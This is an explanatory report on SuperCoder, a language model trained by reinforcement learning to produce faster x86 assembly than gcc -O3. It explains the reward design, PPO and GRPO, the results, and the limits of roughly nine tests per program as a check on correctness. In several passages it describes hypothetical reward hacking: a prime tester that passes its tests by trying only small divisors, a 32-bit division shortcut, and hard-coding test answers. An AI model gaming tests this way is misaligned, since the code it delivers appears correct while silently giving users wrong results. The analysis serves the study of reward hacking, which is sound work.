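# Training language models by reinforcement learning to write x86 assembly faster than gcc -O3

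## Compilers, superoptimization and a reward for speed

Programmers write much of the world's software in languages such as C, and a compiler translates it into instructions that a processor can run. A good compiler also tries to make those instructions run fast. *Improving Assembly Code Performance with Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group led from Stanford University tried using a language model for part of that second job. The model, which the group later named SuperCoder, reads a C program together with the assembly code (the human-readable form of a processor's instructions) that a standard compiler, gcc, made from it. It then writes new assembly code meant to do the same thing in less time. Most of the difficulty is in making sure that the new code still does the same thing. The group trained the model by rewarding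 it for the measured speed of the code it wrote.

### From C to an executable

Here is a complete C function, three lines long:

```c
int times_nine(int x) {
    return 9 * x;
}
```

For a 64-bit x86 processor, the kind that Intel and AMD make for most personal computers and servers, gcc with optimization switched on turns it into this:

```
times_nine:
    leal (%rdi,%rdi,8), %eax
    ret
```

The names with percent signs are registers, small storage slots inside the processor. On Linux the caller passes x in the register rdi and reads the result from eax. The first instruction adds rdi to eight times rdi and puts the sum, nine times x, in eax. The second returns to the caller. Instead of a multiplication instruction, gcc has used one that Intel designed for computing memory addresses, because it can do this sum in one fast step. Without optimization gcc produces a much more literal translation,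 which writes x to memory, reads it back, and then shifts and adds.

An assembler then converts the assembly text into the binary codes that the processor executes. A linker joins those codes to library routines, such as the one that prints to the screen, and produces an executable file.

SuperCoder intervenes between the compiler and the assembler, where there are few safeguards. A C compiler rejects many kinds of mistakes, such as a function call with the wrong number of arguments, but an assembler rejects little beyond misspelt instructions. If the 8 in the listing above were a 4, the assembler would still accept the code, and the function would return five times x.

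Real programs are longer. The programs that Wei and colleagues collected from programming-contest submissions average about 22 lines of C and about 130 lines of assembly.

### What gcc -O3 does and what it leaves undone

With the flag -O3, gcc applies a high level of optimization, running the program through a long series of transformations. It copies small functions into the places that call them, moves calculations out of loops when their result never changes, rearranges loops so that one instruction handles several numbers, and chooses which values to keep in registers. Compiler engineers designed each transformation to keep the program's behaviour unchanged, and they have tuned the series over decades.

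The code that gcc -O3 produces is usually good, but it isn't guaranteed to be the best possible. One reason is that gcc applies its transformations in sequence, and one transformation can enable or prevent another. No single order suits every program, which compiler writers call the phase ordering problem. Another reason is that gcc has to handle every valid C program, so it applies a transformation only where its analysis shows that doing so is safe. If gcc can't rule out that two pointers refer to the same memory location, it has to generate code that works when they do, even if they never do in the program being compiled.

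Wei and colleagues give an example of an optimization that gcc -O3 did not make. A short C function counts the 1s in a number's binary form by checking the last bit, shifting the number by one bit, and repeating until the number is zero. gcc -O3 kept this loop, but Claude Opus 4, a general-purpose model from Anthropic that they tested for comparison, replaced it with popcnt, a single instruction that counts the 1s directly.

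This is a real improvement, but the comparison is not quite fair. The original 64-bit x86 instruction set did not include popcnt, and unless the user names a newer processor, gcc generates code that will run on all 64-bit x86 processors. The model's version only had to run on the machine used to test it. The example therefore reflects both gcc's failure to recognize the loop and the fact that the model's code did not have to support older hardware.

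### Superoptimization and equivalence

Superoptimization searches directly for a faster program instead of applying a fixed list of transformations. Henley, a programmer who set out to build a toy superoptimizer for an invented assembly language, describes the simplest method, which is to generate every possible sequence of instructions and test each one for equivalence to the original. The idea dates from 1987. If there are 1,000 ways to fill in one line of assembly, which is a modest guess, there are 10^15 programs of five lines and 10^390 programs of 130 lines, far too many to enumerate.

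Practical superoptimizers therefore sample the space more cleverly, and have mostly stayed with short programs. According to Wei's Stanford dissertation, *Language Models for Program Reasoning and Optimization* (2026), programs in earlier datasets were typically under 15 lines long, without loops. Short code is attractive partly because a tool can prove things about it. The dissertation describes a conventional superoptimizer that produced a version of another function that counts 1s and formally verified that it was equivalent to the compiler's.

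The goal is simple to write down. Let P be the program that gcc -O3 produced, the baseline. Let P′ be a candidate, an assembly program that the model proposes in its place. Write P(x) for the output of P on input x, X for the set of all allowed inputs, and t for running time. The task is then:

> find P′ with t(P′) < t(P), such that P′(x) = P(x) for every x in X.

The condition after "such that" is equivalence. It covers every allowed input, including the ones that no user has typed yet.

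No algorithm can check that condition for all pairs of programs, so the problem is called undecidable. Let P be a program that prints 0 and stops. For any program Q, let P′ be a program that runs Q, discards its output, then prints 0 and stops. P and P′ behave identically exactly when Q finishes. An algorithm that could decide equivalence for every pair of programs could therefore also decide whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

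The theorem rules out a single method that works for every pair of programs, but it doesn't rule out a proof for a particular pair, and people have produced many such proofs. Small functions can even be checked without a proof. times_nine takes a 32-bit number, so an ordinary computer can try all of its roughly 4.3 billion possible arguments. Testing every input quickly becomes impractical as the inputs get larger. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, which would take about 10^22 years to test at a billion per second. Both proof and exhaustive testing get hard for programs with loops, memory and text input of any length, as contest programs have.

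Wei and colleagues take the usual way out, which is to test. For each program they have a finite list of inputs x₁, …, xₙ with expected outputs y₁, …, yₙ, and they count a candidate as correct if it assembles and links into an executable and

> P′(xᵢ) = yᵢ for i = 1, …, n.

Here n averages about nine. The expected outputs come from running the original contest submission, so the assembly has to match that program's outputs, whether or not the program solved the contest problem. The paper openly describes the tests as an approximation to equivalence. Wei writes more bluntly in his dissertation that such assembly "lacks correctness guarantees".

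He also describes a related project in which the danger is smaller. Language models write the policies that place parts of a parallel program on different pieces of hardware, and the underlying system rejects an invalid policy with an explicit error. A bad policy wastes some time but does not change the program's results. Assembly code has no such safeguard, so a wrong candidate may run to the end and print a wrong number instead of crashing.

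### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, a model writes a response to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives the response a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that responses with better-than-expected rewards become more likely. For a chat assistant, the reward often comes from a second model that imitates human judgements, but an ordinary program can do the scoring when the task has a checkable outcome. Wei and colleagues assemble the code the model writes, run it on the tests and time it. The reward is the measured speedup if every test passes and zero if any test fails. This approach suits the task because it requires only a way to recognize assembly programs that beat gcc, whereas training by imitation would require a large stock of them.

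That is also the weak point, because the model learns from the score, which is only a stand-in for what people want. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

Suppose a C program checks whether a number is prime by trying to divide it by every smaller number from 2 upwards until one goes in. Its nine tests are 2, 9, 15, 31, 49, 97, 100, 119 and 1,000,003. A model proposes a candidate that tries only 2, 3, 5 and 7 as divisors and treats those four numbers themselves as prime. The candidate passes all nine tests. For 1,000,003, which is prime, the original does about a million divisions and the candidate does four, so the candidate earns a high reward. But it also wrongly reports that 121, 143, 169 and infinitely many other numbers are prime.

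A competent programmer would have sped up the same program by stopping at the square root, which is correct for every input and needs about 1,000 divisions for the last test. On a modern processor, the difference in time between 1,000 divisions and four is negligible compared with the time it takes to start the program. The correct program and the incorrect one would therefore earn about the same reward, and any difference would favor the incorrect one.

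A model could write such a prime tester without scheming or even having seen the tests. Wei and colleagues keep the test cases out of the prompt, which makes it hard for a model to write a program that simply stores the nine answers. But a model could still arrive at the short list of divisors just by leaving out work. The prime tester is an invented example, so it isn't evidence that SuperCoder writes programs like this, but it does show that a model could write them and still score well.

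### The SuperCoder project

Anjiang Wei led the work as a doctoral student at Stanford and has since become a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Wei's collaborators were Tarun Suresh, Yinglun Xu and Gagandeep Singh of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Huanmi Tan of Carnegie Mellon University, Ke Wang of Visa Research, and Alex Aiken, Wei's advisor at Stanford. Aiken also co-wrote a well-known 2013 paper on superoptimization by random search.

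The group first posted the paper in May 2025. The NeurIPS conference website lists it under its original title, *Improving Assembly Code Performance with Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*. In September 2025 the group retitled it *SuperCoder*, and in January 2026 they revised it. The figures moved a little along the way. The first version gave a pass rate of 96.0% and an average speedup of 1.47. Later text gives averages over five runs, and these are the numbers that people now usually mean:

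On 200 programs kept out of training, SuperCoder's candidates passed every test for 95.0% of the programs and ran on average 1.46 times as fast as the output of gcc -O3. This average counts any candidate that failed or ran slower than gcc's output as a speedup of 1.

In the first version of the paper, Wei and colleagues treat superoptimization as a rival approach, limited to small programs without loops because it relies on formal proof. They propose testing as a way past that limit. Later they call the language models themselves superoptimizers. The term fits the search, since the model looks for faster programs that the compiler would not produce. It fits less well for correctness, because a superoptimizer in the strict sense guarantees an equivalent program, while SuperCoder returns one that has not yet been found to differ from the original.

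SuperCoder also depends heavily on a compiler, because it has learned to edit gcc's assembly rather than to compile C itself. When Wei and colleagues gave it only the C code, it produced nothing that would assemble.

How much weight the 95.0% and the 1.46 speedup deserve depends on three questions. How much does passing about nine tests establish about untested inputs? What faults would a comparison of outputs miss, such as a change to a register that the function should have preserved? What does the speedup measure when it is averaged over small contest programs on one set of inputs, with every failure counted as 1?

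## The training loop and the reward

SuperCoder was trained from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an openly available coding model from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters. Of the models that Wei and colleagues first tried, it passed the tests on the most programs, about 61%, but its average speedup was only 1.10. Meta's llm-compiler-13b, which had already been trained on assembly code, averaged 1.34, but they chose a general coding model to avoid depending on one built for compiler work.

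### Choosing the programs

The programs come from CodeNet, an IBM collection that includes more than 8 million contest submissions in C and C++. Wei and colleagues used 7,872 of them for training and held back 200 for evaluation. They chose programs that sped up the most when gcc went from -O0, which switches optimization off, to -O3. On the 200 evaluation programs, that change makes the code 2.65 times as fast on average.

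One argument for selecting programs that gain a lot from -O3 is that they tend to have complex logic, and that starting from code gcc has already improved a great deal makes the task harder. It isn't obvious that the task does get harder, because a large gain shows that gcc found a lot to improve, which is only weak evidence about how much it left. The selection probably helped by removing many programs that finish almost as soon as they start. These can't gain much from -O3 because they spend most of their running time starting up. The running times of the remaining programs depend on their code, so a reward for speed can reflect improvements to it.

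To check whether their selection of programs had inflated the results, Wei and colleagues also drew 200 programs from CodeNet at random. SuperCoder passed every test on 93.5% of them, and its average speedup was 1.57, higher than the 1.46 it reached on the selected programs, so the selection did not inflate its score. Claude Opus 4, which produced the fastest code of the general-purpose models, had an average speedup of 1.43 on the selected programs but only 1.10 on the random ones. Wei and colleagues write that their conclusions remain "largely unchanged", which is fair for SuperCoder, but they don't explain why its lead over Claude Opus 4 grew from 0.03 to 0.47.

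Neither evaluation set shares a program with the training data, but the model may well have trained on other contestants' solutions to the same problems. CodeNet has many submissions for each contest problem, and Wei and colleagues describe separating the programs but not the problems. The scores are therefore better evidence of how the model handles new solutions to familiar kinds of problem than of how it handles unfamiliar code.

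### One training step

Each training step uses a batch of 16 programs. For each program, the prompt contains the C source, the assembly from gcc -O3, and an instruction to write "highly optimized x86-64 assembly code" with no comments or explanation. The prompt does not include the tests. The prompt and the response are each limited to 2,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). That is enough for a program of ordinary length, but not for a rewrite that makes the code several times longer, as some compiler optimizations do by copying the body of a loop many times.

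The model writes its candidate one token at a time, picking each token at random according to the probabilities it computes. The temperature setting controls how random these choices are. Wei and colleagues set it to 0.5, which favors likely tokens more than the computed probabilities alone would. Training needs some randomness because a model that always wrote the same program would never find a better one.

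An assembler and a linker try to build an executable from the candidate. If they succeed, the training code runs the program's tests. If the candidate passes them all, the reward is its speedup over the baseline. For example, if the baseline takes 30 milliseconds and the candidate takes 20, the reward is 30/20 = 1.5. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters and moves on to the next batch.

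The training run was small enough for a single machine with four Nvidia A100 processors. It lasted one epoch, or one pass through the 7,872 programs, in 492 batches of 16. Each program comes up only once, so the model never returns to one it failed on. What it learns from one program helps only if it carries over to others, so the training scores can't have come from memorizing answers to particular programs.

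Wei and colleagues describe the task as a contextual bandit, a problem in which the learner sees a situation, makes one choice and receives one reward. Here the choice is an entire assembly program of about 130 lines. The reward doesn't show which line caused a failure, when it is zero, or which line saved time, when it is 1.5. The algorithm has to infer this statistically from thousands of candidates.

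### From a score to an update

For most of their work they used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update moves the model. PPO adjusts the parameters to maximize this quantity:

> E[ min( ρ(θ)·Â, clip(ρ(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â ) ], where ρ(θ) = π_θ(a | q) / π_old(a | q)

Here q is the prompt, a is the candidate the model wrote, and θ is the model's parameters. π_θ(a | q) is the probability that a model with those parameters writes a in response to q, and π_old is the same probability under the model as it was when it wrote the candidate. The ratio ρ = π_θ / π_old starts at 1 and rises above 1 as the update makes the candidate more likely. Implementations usually compute this ratio for each token rather than for the whole candidate. E is the average over prompts and candidates.

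Â (pronounced "A hat") is the estimated advantage, which measures how much better the candidate did than predicted. A critic, a second model trained alongside the first, predicts the reward. If the critic predicts 0.9 for a program and the candidate earns 1.5, the advantage is about 0.6, and PPO makes the candidate more likely. If the candidate fails a test and earns 0, the advantage is about −0.9, and PPO makes it less likely. A reward of 1.1 therefore gives a positive advantage if the critic predicted 0.8 and a negative one if it predicted 1.6. The critic's learning rate, which sets the size of its adjustments, was 10⁻⁵, ten times the rate for the model that writes the assembly.

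The function clip holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The paper gives no value for ε, but 0.2 is a common choice. With ε at 0.2 and an advantage of 0.6, the quantity PPO maximizes rises to 0.72 when the candidate is 1.2 times as likely as before. Making the candidate even more likely doesn't increase it further. When rewards are noisy, this limits how much one lucky timing can change the model.

The group also trained a version with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without a critic. The model writes several candidates for the same prompt, and each candidate's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

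> Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that four candidates for one program earn rewards of 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.5. Their mean is 1 and their standard deviation is about 0.61, so the advantages are −1.63, 0, 0.82 and 0.82. GRPO saves the memory a critic would use, but it requires assembling, testing and timing several candidates per program. If all four earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the rewards provide no training signal.

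### What the reward pays for

Write s for the candidate's speedup, t(P)/t(P′). The reward that produced SuperCoder is:

> r = s, if the candidate assembles, links and passes every test
>
> r = 0, otherwise

Researchers call a reward like this sparse, because it gives no credit for partial success. In the first version of the paper, Wei and colleagues compared it with a graded reward:

> r = −1, if the candidate does not assemble and link
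>
> r = the fraction of tests passed, if it fails at least one
>
> r = 1 + α·s, if it passes them all

The constant α sets how much speed counts once the candidate passes.

Under the sparse reward, the model always has the safe option of copying the baseline. A copy passes every test with a speedup of 1, so its reward is 1 apart from timing noise. A rewrite that passes with probability p, and has a speedup of s when it does, has an average reward of p × s, so it beats copying only if p × s is greater than 1. The smaller the speedup, the more likely the rewrite must be to pass. The probability has to exceed 0.91 for a speedup of 1.1, 0.67 for a speedup of 1.5, and only 0.5 for a speedup of 2.

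The evaluation works differently, because its fallback rule counts a failure as a speedup of 1, on the grounds that a user could simply keep gcc's version. The same gamble then scores

> p × s + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 + p × (s − 1),

which is greater than 1 for any s above 1, however small p is. A rewrite with a speedup of 1.5 and a 50% chance of passing averages 0.75 in training and 1.25 in evaluation. In training it does worse than a copy, and in evaluation it does better.

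So the training reward is stricter than the published score about failures that the tests detect, but neither penalizes failures that the tests miss. The p in these formulas is the probability of passing the tests, not of being equivalent to the baseline. A wrong program that passes, like the prime tester described earlier, gets full credit for its speed in both training and evaluation. The graded reward has the same weakness.

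### The results

In his dissertation, Wei gives 95% confidence intervals for the averages over five runs. SuperCoder trained with PPO averaged a speedup of 1.46 ± 0.12. The GRPO version passed the tests on 94.7% of programs and averaged 1.44 ± 0.07, and he calls the two nearly identical.

The published figures also put a limit on what each model would earn under the training reward. A failed candidate contributes 1 to the evaluation average and 0 to the training average, so the average training reward can't exceed the average speedup minus the failure rate. (It can be lower, because the fallback rule also raises slow candidates to 1 and the training reward does not.)

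| Model | Pass rate | Average speedup in evaluation | Upper limit on average training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying gcc's output | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, before training | 61.4% | 1.10 | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.5% | 1.43 | 0.95 |
| Graded reward (first version) | 94.5% | 1.38 | 1.33 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.5% | 1.39 | 1.32 |
| GRPO, sparse reward | 94.7% | 1.44 | 1.39 |
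| PPO, sparse reward (first version) | 96.0% | 1.47 | 1.43 |
| PPO, sparse reward (five runs) | 95.0% | 1.46 | 1.41 |

Claude Opus 4 is nearly level with SuperCoder on average speedup, although it fails on almost half the programs. Its passing candidates average a speedup of about 1.83, against about 1.48 for SuperCoder, which training pushed towards smaller but more reliable gains. Claude Opus 4 would have earned a higher training reward by copying the baseline every time, but someone who can test each candidate and discard the failures might reasonably prefer its riskier rewrites.

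The untrained Qwen model earns a reward of at most 0.71, less than it would get by copying the gcc -O3 assembly, so at the start of training it could have raised its reward just by changing less. If it had learned only that, its speedup would have stayed near 1, but the trained model, SuperCoder, had a 25th-percentile speedup of 1.17.

A rough calculation separates the gain in reliability from the gain in speed. Before training, 61.4% of candidates passed, and those had an average speedup of about 1.16. Raising only the pass rate, to 95%, would have brought the overall average to about 1.15, while raising only the speedup of passing candidates, to 1.48, would have brought it to about 1.30. More of the improvement therefore seems to have come from writing faster programs than from failing less. The calculation ignores the likelihood that the programs the model newly learned to handle differ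 from those it could already handle.

### Did the sparse reward really win?

In the first version of the paper, the sparse reward produced a speedup of 1.47x and a pass rate of 96.0%, compared with 1.38x and 94.5% for the graded reward. Wei and colleagues explain that the base model already passed the tests on 61.0% of programs, so correctness wasn't the bottleneck, and that rewarding speed directly gave a stronger signal.

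The sparse reward could work because Qwen, with gcc's assembly in the prompt, started with a pass rate of 61%. At that rate, about 10 of the 16 candidates in the first batch would earn something. A learner that always fails would receive only zeros. *RLPF* (2026), which proposes a different way of rewarding fast code, argues that raw speedup rewards carry little information when a program fails to compile, run or pass its tests. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, passed on only 5.0% of programs and would have averaged less than one success per batch. Without gcc's assembly in the prompt, Qwen's pass rate was zero, and the sparse reward would have taught it nothing.

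It's harder to see why the sparse reward should have been better than the graded one. Wei and colleagues tried α at 5 and at 10 and found a negligible difference. With α at 5, dividing the graded reward by 5 doesn't change how it ranks candidates. A candidate that doesn't assemble then earns −0.2, one that fails some tests earns between 0 and 0.2, and one that passes earns s + 0.2, all within 0.2 of the sparse reward. With α at 10, dividing by 10 brings them within 0.1. Partial credit this small seems unlikely to distract the model much from speed. If failed rewrites pass half their tests on average, a rewrite with a speedup of 1.5 needs a pass probability of 0.69 to beat copying under the graded reward with α at 5, compared with 0.67 under the sparse one.

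Chance is a plausible alternative explanation. The pass rates differ by only three programs out of 200, and the speedups differ by 0.09, which is less than the ±0.12 that Wei later reported for SuperCoder alone. That interval probably doesn't include variation between training runs. SuperCoder's pass rate has an interval of ±0.0, meaning that it was the same in all five runs. Five separately trained models would be unlikely to agree so exactly, so these look like five evaluations of one model. It is unknown how much the result would change if the group trained again with a different random seed.

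The comparison shows that partial credit was unnecessary for this model on this task. To show that it was harmful, someone would have to train several models under each reward. Including a weaker starting model would be even more informative, because partial credit ought to help there.

### What supervised fine-tuning could do

For another comparison, the group trained the Qwen model by imitation. They had the untrained model write eight candidates for each program and used the fastest correct one as the training example. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The resulting model passed on 92.5% of the programs and averaged a speedup of 1.39 ± 0.05.

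That is about four fifths of SuperCoder's improvement in speedup and more than nine tenths of its improvement in pass rate. Wei concludes that reinforcement learning did slightly better and suits an open-ended task, because it optimizes for speed directly instead of copying examples. But imitation came close using only the untrained model's own output, so that model must already have been able to write good candidates occasionally, and mostly needed to learn to write them consistently. Consistent with this, when Wei let the untrained model write eight candidates for each evaluation program and kept the best, its average speedup came close to what SuperCoder achieved with one.

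Adding two worked examples to the prompt lowered the untrained model's pass rate from 61.4% to 35.0%, and adding four lowered it to 30.5%. Average speedup did not improve in either case.

Reinforcement learning also seems to have enabled SuperCoder to write faster programs than the untrained model produces in eight attempts, rather than only making good candidates more frequent. With eight tries per program, SuperCoder's average speedup rose from 1.46 to 1.93, far above what the untrained model achieved with the same number. Keeping the fastest of eight measurements favors lucky timings, which may account for some of the increase, but the untrained model had the same advantage.

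The imitation route is also subject to the reward's problems, because this kind of supervised fine-tuning amounts to one round of learning from the same test results and run times. A wrong program that passed its tests and ran fastest would have gone into the training set as an example to imitate. Nor did this route necessarily take less computation, since eight candidates for each of 7,872 programs would make nearly 63,000 programs to assemble and test.

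### Replications and successors

As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of SuperCoder's training, or another language model trained on CPU assembly with a reward for speed. The nearest precedent is *CuAsmRL* (He and Yoneki, 2025), which trained a small neural network, not a language model, to speed up assembly code for Nvidia graphics processors. Like SuperCoder, it starts from code that a compiler has already optimized and learns from measured performance. But it can only reorder existing instructions. At each step it swaps one with the instruction above or below, after an analysis of which instructions depend on which. It made programs 9% faster on average and 26% faster at best. Reordering gives it far fewer ways to alter what a program does than a model that rewrites the whole text has, but also much less to gain.

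Other groups have taken up the task without using the same training method. In *InCoder-32B*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter coding model on several benchmarks, including SuperCoder's. They trained the model on examples that had passed execution checks, without a reward for speed. In *QiMeng-NeuComBack* (2025), a language model translates a compiler's internal representation of a program into assembly. The researchers improved the model's prompts and left its parameters unchanged. Its assembly was sometimes faster than that of LLVM, gcc's main open-source alternative, at -O3. In one case, LLVM's code searched an array one number at a time, while the model's code compared four at once. *AsmEvo* (2026), which cites SuperCoder as earlier work, describes a system for AMD graphics processors that compares each candidate's behavior with the original program's before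 timing it.

Speed rewards are more common among models that write source code, but they don't always work there. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* that simply adding running time to a pass-or-fail reward barely helped. Their model wrote each program from scratch, and they point out that the task is easier for systems that start with an existing program. SuperCoder starts with a working program that gcc has already optimized.

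*Improving HPC Code Generation Capability of LLMs via Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a training run in which the reward was the number of calculations per second that the model's code achieved on a real machine. The model learned to write plain loops that the compiler could convert into vector instructions, which handle several numbers at once. These loops gave higher and steadier speeds than complicated code with hand-written vector instructions. SuperCoder can't rely on the compiler in this way because it edits the program after gcc has finished.

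## What passing the tests establishes

Since an assembler catches few mistakes, both the reward in training and the 95.0% pass rate in the evaluation rest mainly on the tests.

### Where the tests come from

Training programs have an average of 8.86 tests each, and evaluation programs have 8.92. CodeNet doesn't include inputs for every problem, so Wei and colleagues took inputs from CodeContests, a dataset described in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022).

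Contest websites rarely publish their real tests, so CodeContests includes many tests generated by mutating, or altering, existing inputs. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checked all 1.18 million generated tests and found that only 67.1% obeyed the rules of their problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) gives the example of an input of zero where the problem promises a positive integer. Correct programs can give different outputs for such an input, and some problems also allow several right answers where the dataset accepts only one. In 35 of the 122 problems that *Large Language Monkeys* examined, solutions labelled correct failed the tests.

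Wei and colleagues avoid much of this trouble by replacing the expected outputs in CodeContests with the original submission's output. They do this because many CodeNet submissions are wrong answers to the contest problem, and even the accepted ones don't reliably pass every test.

Matching the original program's output is a sensible standard for an optimizer, which should preserve a program's behavior, bugs included. But "correct" here means only that a candidate agrees with the original program on about nine inputs. Some of those inputs probably break the contest's rules, and for them the recorded output is whatever the original happened to print. A candidate could fail such a test even though it works on every input the contest allows.

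Wei and colleagues also don't explain why SuperCoder's programs have so few tests. CodeContests has an average of 101 per problem, more than ten times as many.

### What the coverage figures mean

In his dissertation, Wei supports the quality of the tests by reporting that they reach 96.2% line coverage and 87.3% branch coverage on the evaluation programs. Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that at least one test runs. Branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of a program's decisions, such as the two outcomes of an if statement, that occur in at least one test. Wei doesn't say which code he measured, but it was presumably the original C programs, since he gives the figures as a property of the dataset and not of any model's output.

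The programs are about 22 lines long, so 96.2% line coverage leaves less than one line unrun in the average program. Branch coverage is lower, with about one branch outcome in eight never occurring in the tests. A candidate could do anything in those cases and still pass.

Wei argues that high line coverage helps by "substantially reducing the risk of undetected errors". That is fair for some errors, such as deleting a line that the program needs on most inputs. But running a line once doesn't check what it does with other values. The function times_nine from the start of this report computes its result in one line with no branches, so a single test with x = 0 gives it 100% coverage on both measures. The faulty version that returns five times x passes the same test, because it also returns 0.

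Line coverage also stops being informative after relatively few tests. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark built from other contest problems, has 246.4 tests per problem and reaches 99.60% line coverage. That is about 28 times as many tests as SuperCoder's programs have, but only 3.4 percentage points more coverage. If the extra tests catch more faults, they mostly do so by running the same lines with different values.

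Tests that run every line of the original can also miss branches that only the candidate has. Suppose the original sums an array with a simple loop, one number at a time. The candidate adds four at a time, then uses a second loop for any left over. If every test uses an array whose length is a multiple of four, the candidate's second loop never runs, and it could contain any mistake without failing a test. Finding this gap requires measuring coverage of the candidate's own instructions. Ordinary tools can do that, but neither the paper nor the dissertation gives such figures.

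### How often a fault gets past nine tests

A little probability gives a sense of how much nine tests can do. Suppose a candidate gives the wrong output on a fraction p of inputs, and that the tests are independent random draws from those inputs. The chance that it passes n tests is

> (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of inputs on which the candidate is wrong | Chance of passing 9 tests | Chance of passing 101 tests |
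|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.002 | effectively 0 |
| 10% | 0.39 | 0.00002 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Nine tests usually catch a badly broken program but often miss subtler errors. A candidate that is wrong on 28% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing all nine, so passing them establishes, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 28%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require passing 299 tests.

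The average of nine tests per program probably makes the tests look slightly better than they are. If half the programs had 3 tests and the other half had 15, the average would still be nine, but a fault on 10% of inputs would go undetected 47% of the time, compared with 39% if every program had nine. The additional faults missed in programs with 3 tests would outnumber the additional faults caught in programs with 15. Wei and colleagues don't report how the number of tests varies across programs.

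Assuming that the tests are independent and random can both understate and overstate how much they catch. People who write contest problems choose some tests to expose common mistakes, and one of those may be as useful as many random ones. Mutated inputs tend to resemble the inputs they came from, so nine of them may catch little more than two or three would. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark drawn from major programming competitions, warns that large volumes of random data still miss special and corner cases. An empty list, for example, may be a tiny fraction of possible inputs but come up every day in use.

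### What happens with real contest tests

Li and colleagues found that 30% to 60% of the programs that passed every test in earlier programming-contest datasets were wrong. They report that the extra tests in CodeContests reduced this share to 4%.

Later work rates the same dataset less favorably, partly because it measures a different quantity, the share of known wrong programs that the tests reject. *CodeContests-O* (2026) reports a share of 81.52%, so about 18% of wrong programs pass. *CodeHacker* (2026) first removed the invalid inputs, then found that the tests rejected a little over three quarters of the wrong C++ submissions to 2,000 problems.

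These figures don't necessarily contradict the 4%. Suppose the tests let through 18% of wrong programs. If 50 of 100 programs are wrong, 9 of them pass along with the 50 right ones, so about 15% of the passing programs are wrong. If only 10 of the 100 are wrong, about 2% of the passing programs are. A program that passes is therefore much less likely to be wrong if a careful programmer wrote it.

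Better tests catch more wrong programs but can still miss some. CodeContests+ replaces the mutated inputs with ones from a generator program written for each problem, and a second program checks that they meet the problem's constraints. *CodeContests-O* reports that the larger versions of CodeContests+ reject 89.35% of wrong submissions and that its own tests reject 90.89%. *AetherCode* reports rejecting 100% after experts added tests by hand, but this figure covers only the wrong solutions collected for that benchmark.

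None of these rates applies directly to SuperCoder. A contestant who submits a wrong program has often misunderstood the problem or chosen an algorithm that is too slow. SuperCoder edits a finished program and may damage it. Damaged assembly often crashes on every input, which any test will catch, and this suggests the tests would reject a larger share of SuperCoder's mistakes. But the measured rates come from test sets roughly ten times the size of SuperCoder's, and smaller test sets tend to miss more mistakes.

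One could fairly easily measure how often incorrect assembly passes the tests. *VeriContest* describes how to make deliberately flawed variants of working programs, partly with a language model and partly with a tool that makes small mechanical changes. The same could be done with gcc's assembly by changing one instruction at a time, discarding the changes that don't affect the output on any input, and counting how many of the rest still pass. Wei and colleagues report no measurement of this kind.

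Some evidence suggests that test quality affects what a model learns. Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, once on the original CodeContests and once on the part of CodeContests+ with the most accurate tests. On a separate benchmark, the model trained with the better tests scored 0.812 instead of 0.786 on medium problems and 0.340 instead of 0.329 on hard ones. The gain may have come mainly from no longer penalizing correct programs, because the original tests rejected nearly every correct submission for more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems examined. SuperCoder's training avoided that fault by regenerating the outputs. The relevant fault here is accepting wrong programs, and the experiment is only weak evidence about the harm that does.

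### Shortcuts that depend on the inputs

Some faults make a program faster, and training rewards them as long as the tests miss them. The calculations above leave this out because they assume that faults are accidental and unrelated to speed.

The crudest shortcut would be to store the answers, so that the candidate compares its input with a list of known test inputs and prints the matching output instead of computing it. Storing the answer is correct for the few contest problems that take no input. For the others, the model would need the test cases to write such a program.

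A model needs to know much less to write a program that assumes its inputs fall within a certain range. The prime tester described earlier assumes that its input will never be 121. Another program might reserve space for only 1,000 numbers because that is usually enough, or omit the code that handles negative numbers.

Using narrower integers is a range assumption that is particularly tempting in assembly. Here is a C function that returns the remainder when one 64-bit number is divided by another:

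```c
unsigned long rem(unsigned long a, unsigned long b) {
    return a % b;
}
```

With optimization on, gcc produces this:

```
rem:
    movq %rdi, %rax
    xorl %edx, %edx
    divq %rsi
    movq %rdx, %rax
    ret
```

The first instruction copies a into rax, and the second sets rdx to zero, because divq treats the two registers together as one long number. Then divq divides that number by b and leaves the remainder in rdx. The last two lines move the remainder to the register used for return values and return.

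Now consider this candidate:

```
rem:
    movl %edi, %eax
    xorl %edx, %edx
    divl %esi
    movl %edx, %eax
    ret
```

The candidate has the same five steps, but it reads only the lower 32 bits of each number and uses a 32-bit division. On many older Intel processors, a 64-bit division can take more than twice as long as a 32-bit one, so a program that spends most of its time dividing would speed up considerably. The candidate is right whenever both numbers are below 2³², or about 4.3 billion. For a = 4,294,967,301 and b = 10, the remainder should be 1, but the lower 32 bits of a hold 5, so the candidate returns 5. If b is 2³², its lower 32 bits are all zero, so the program divides by zero and crashes.

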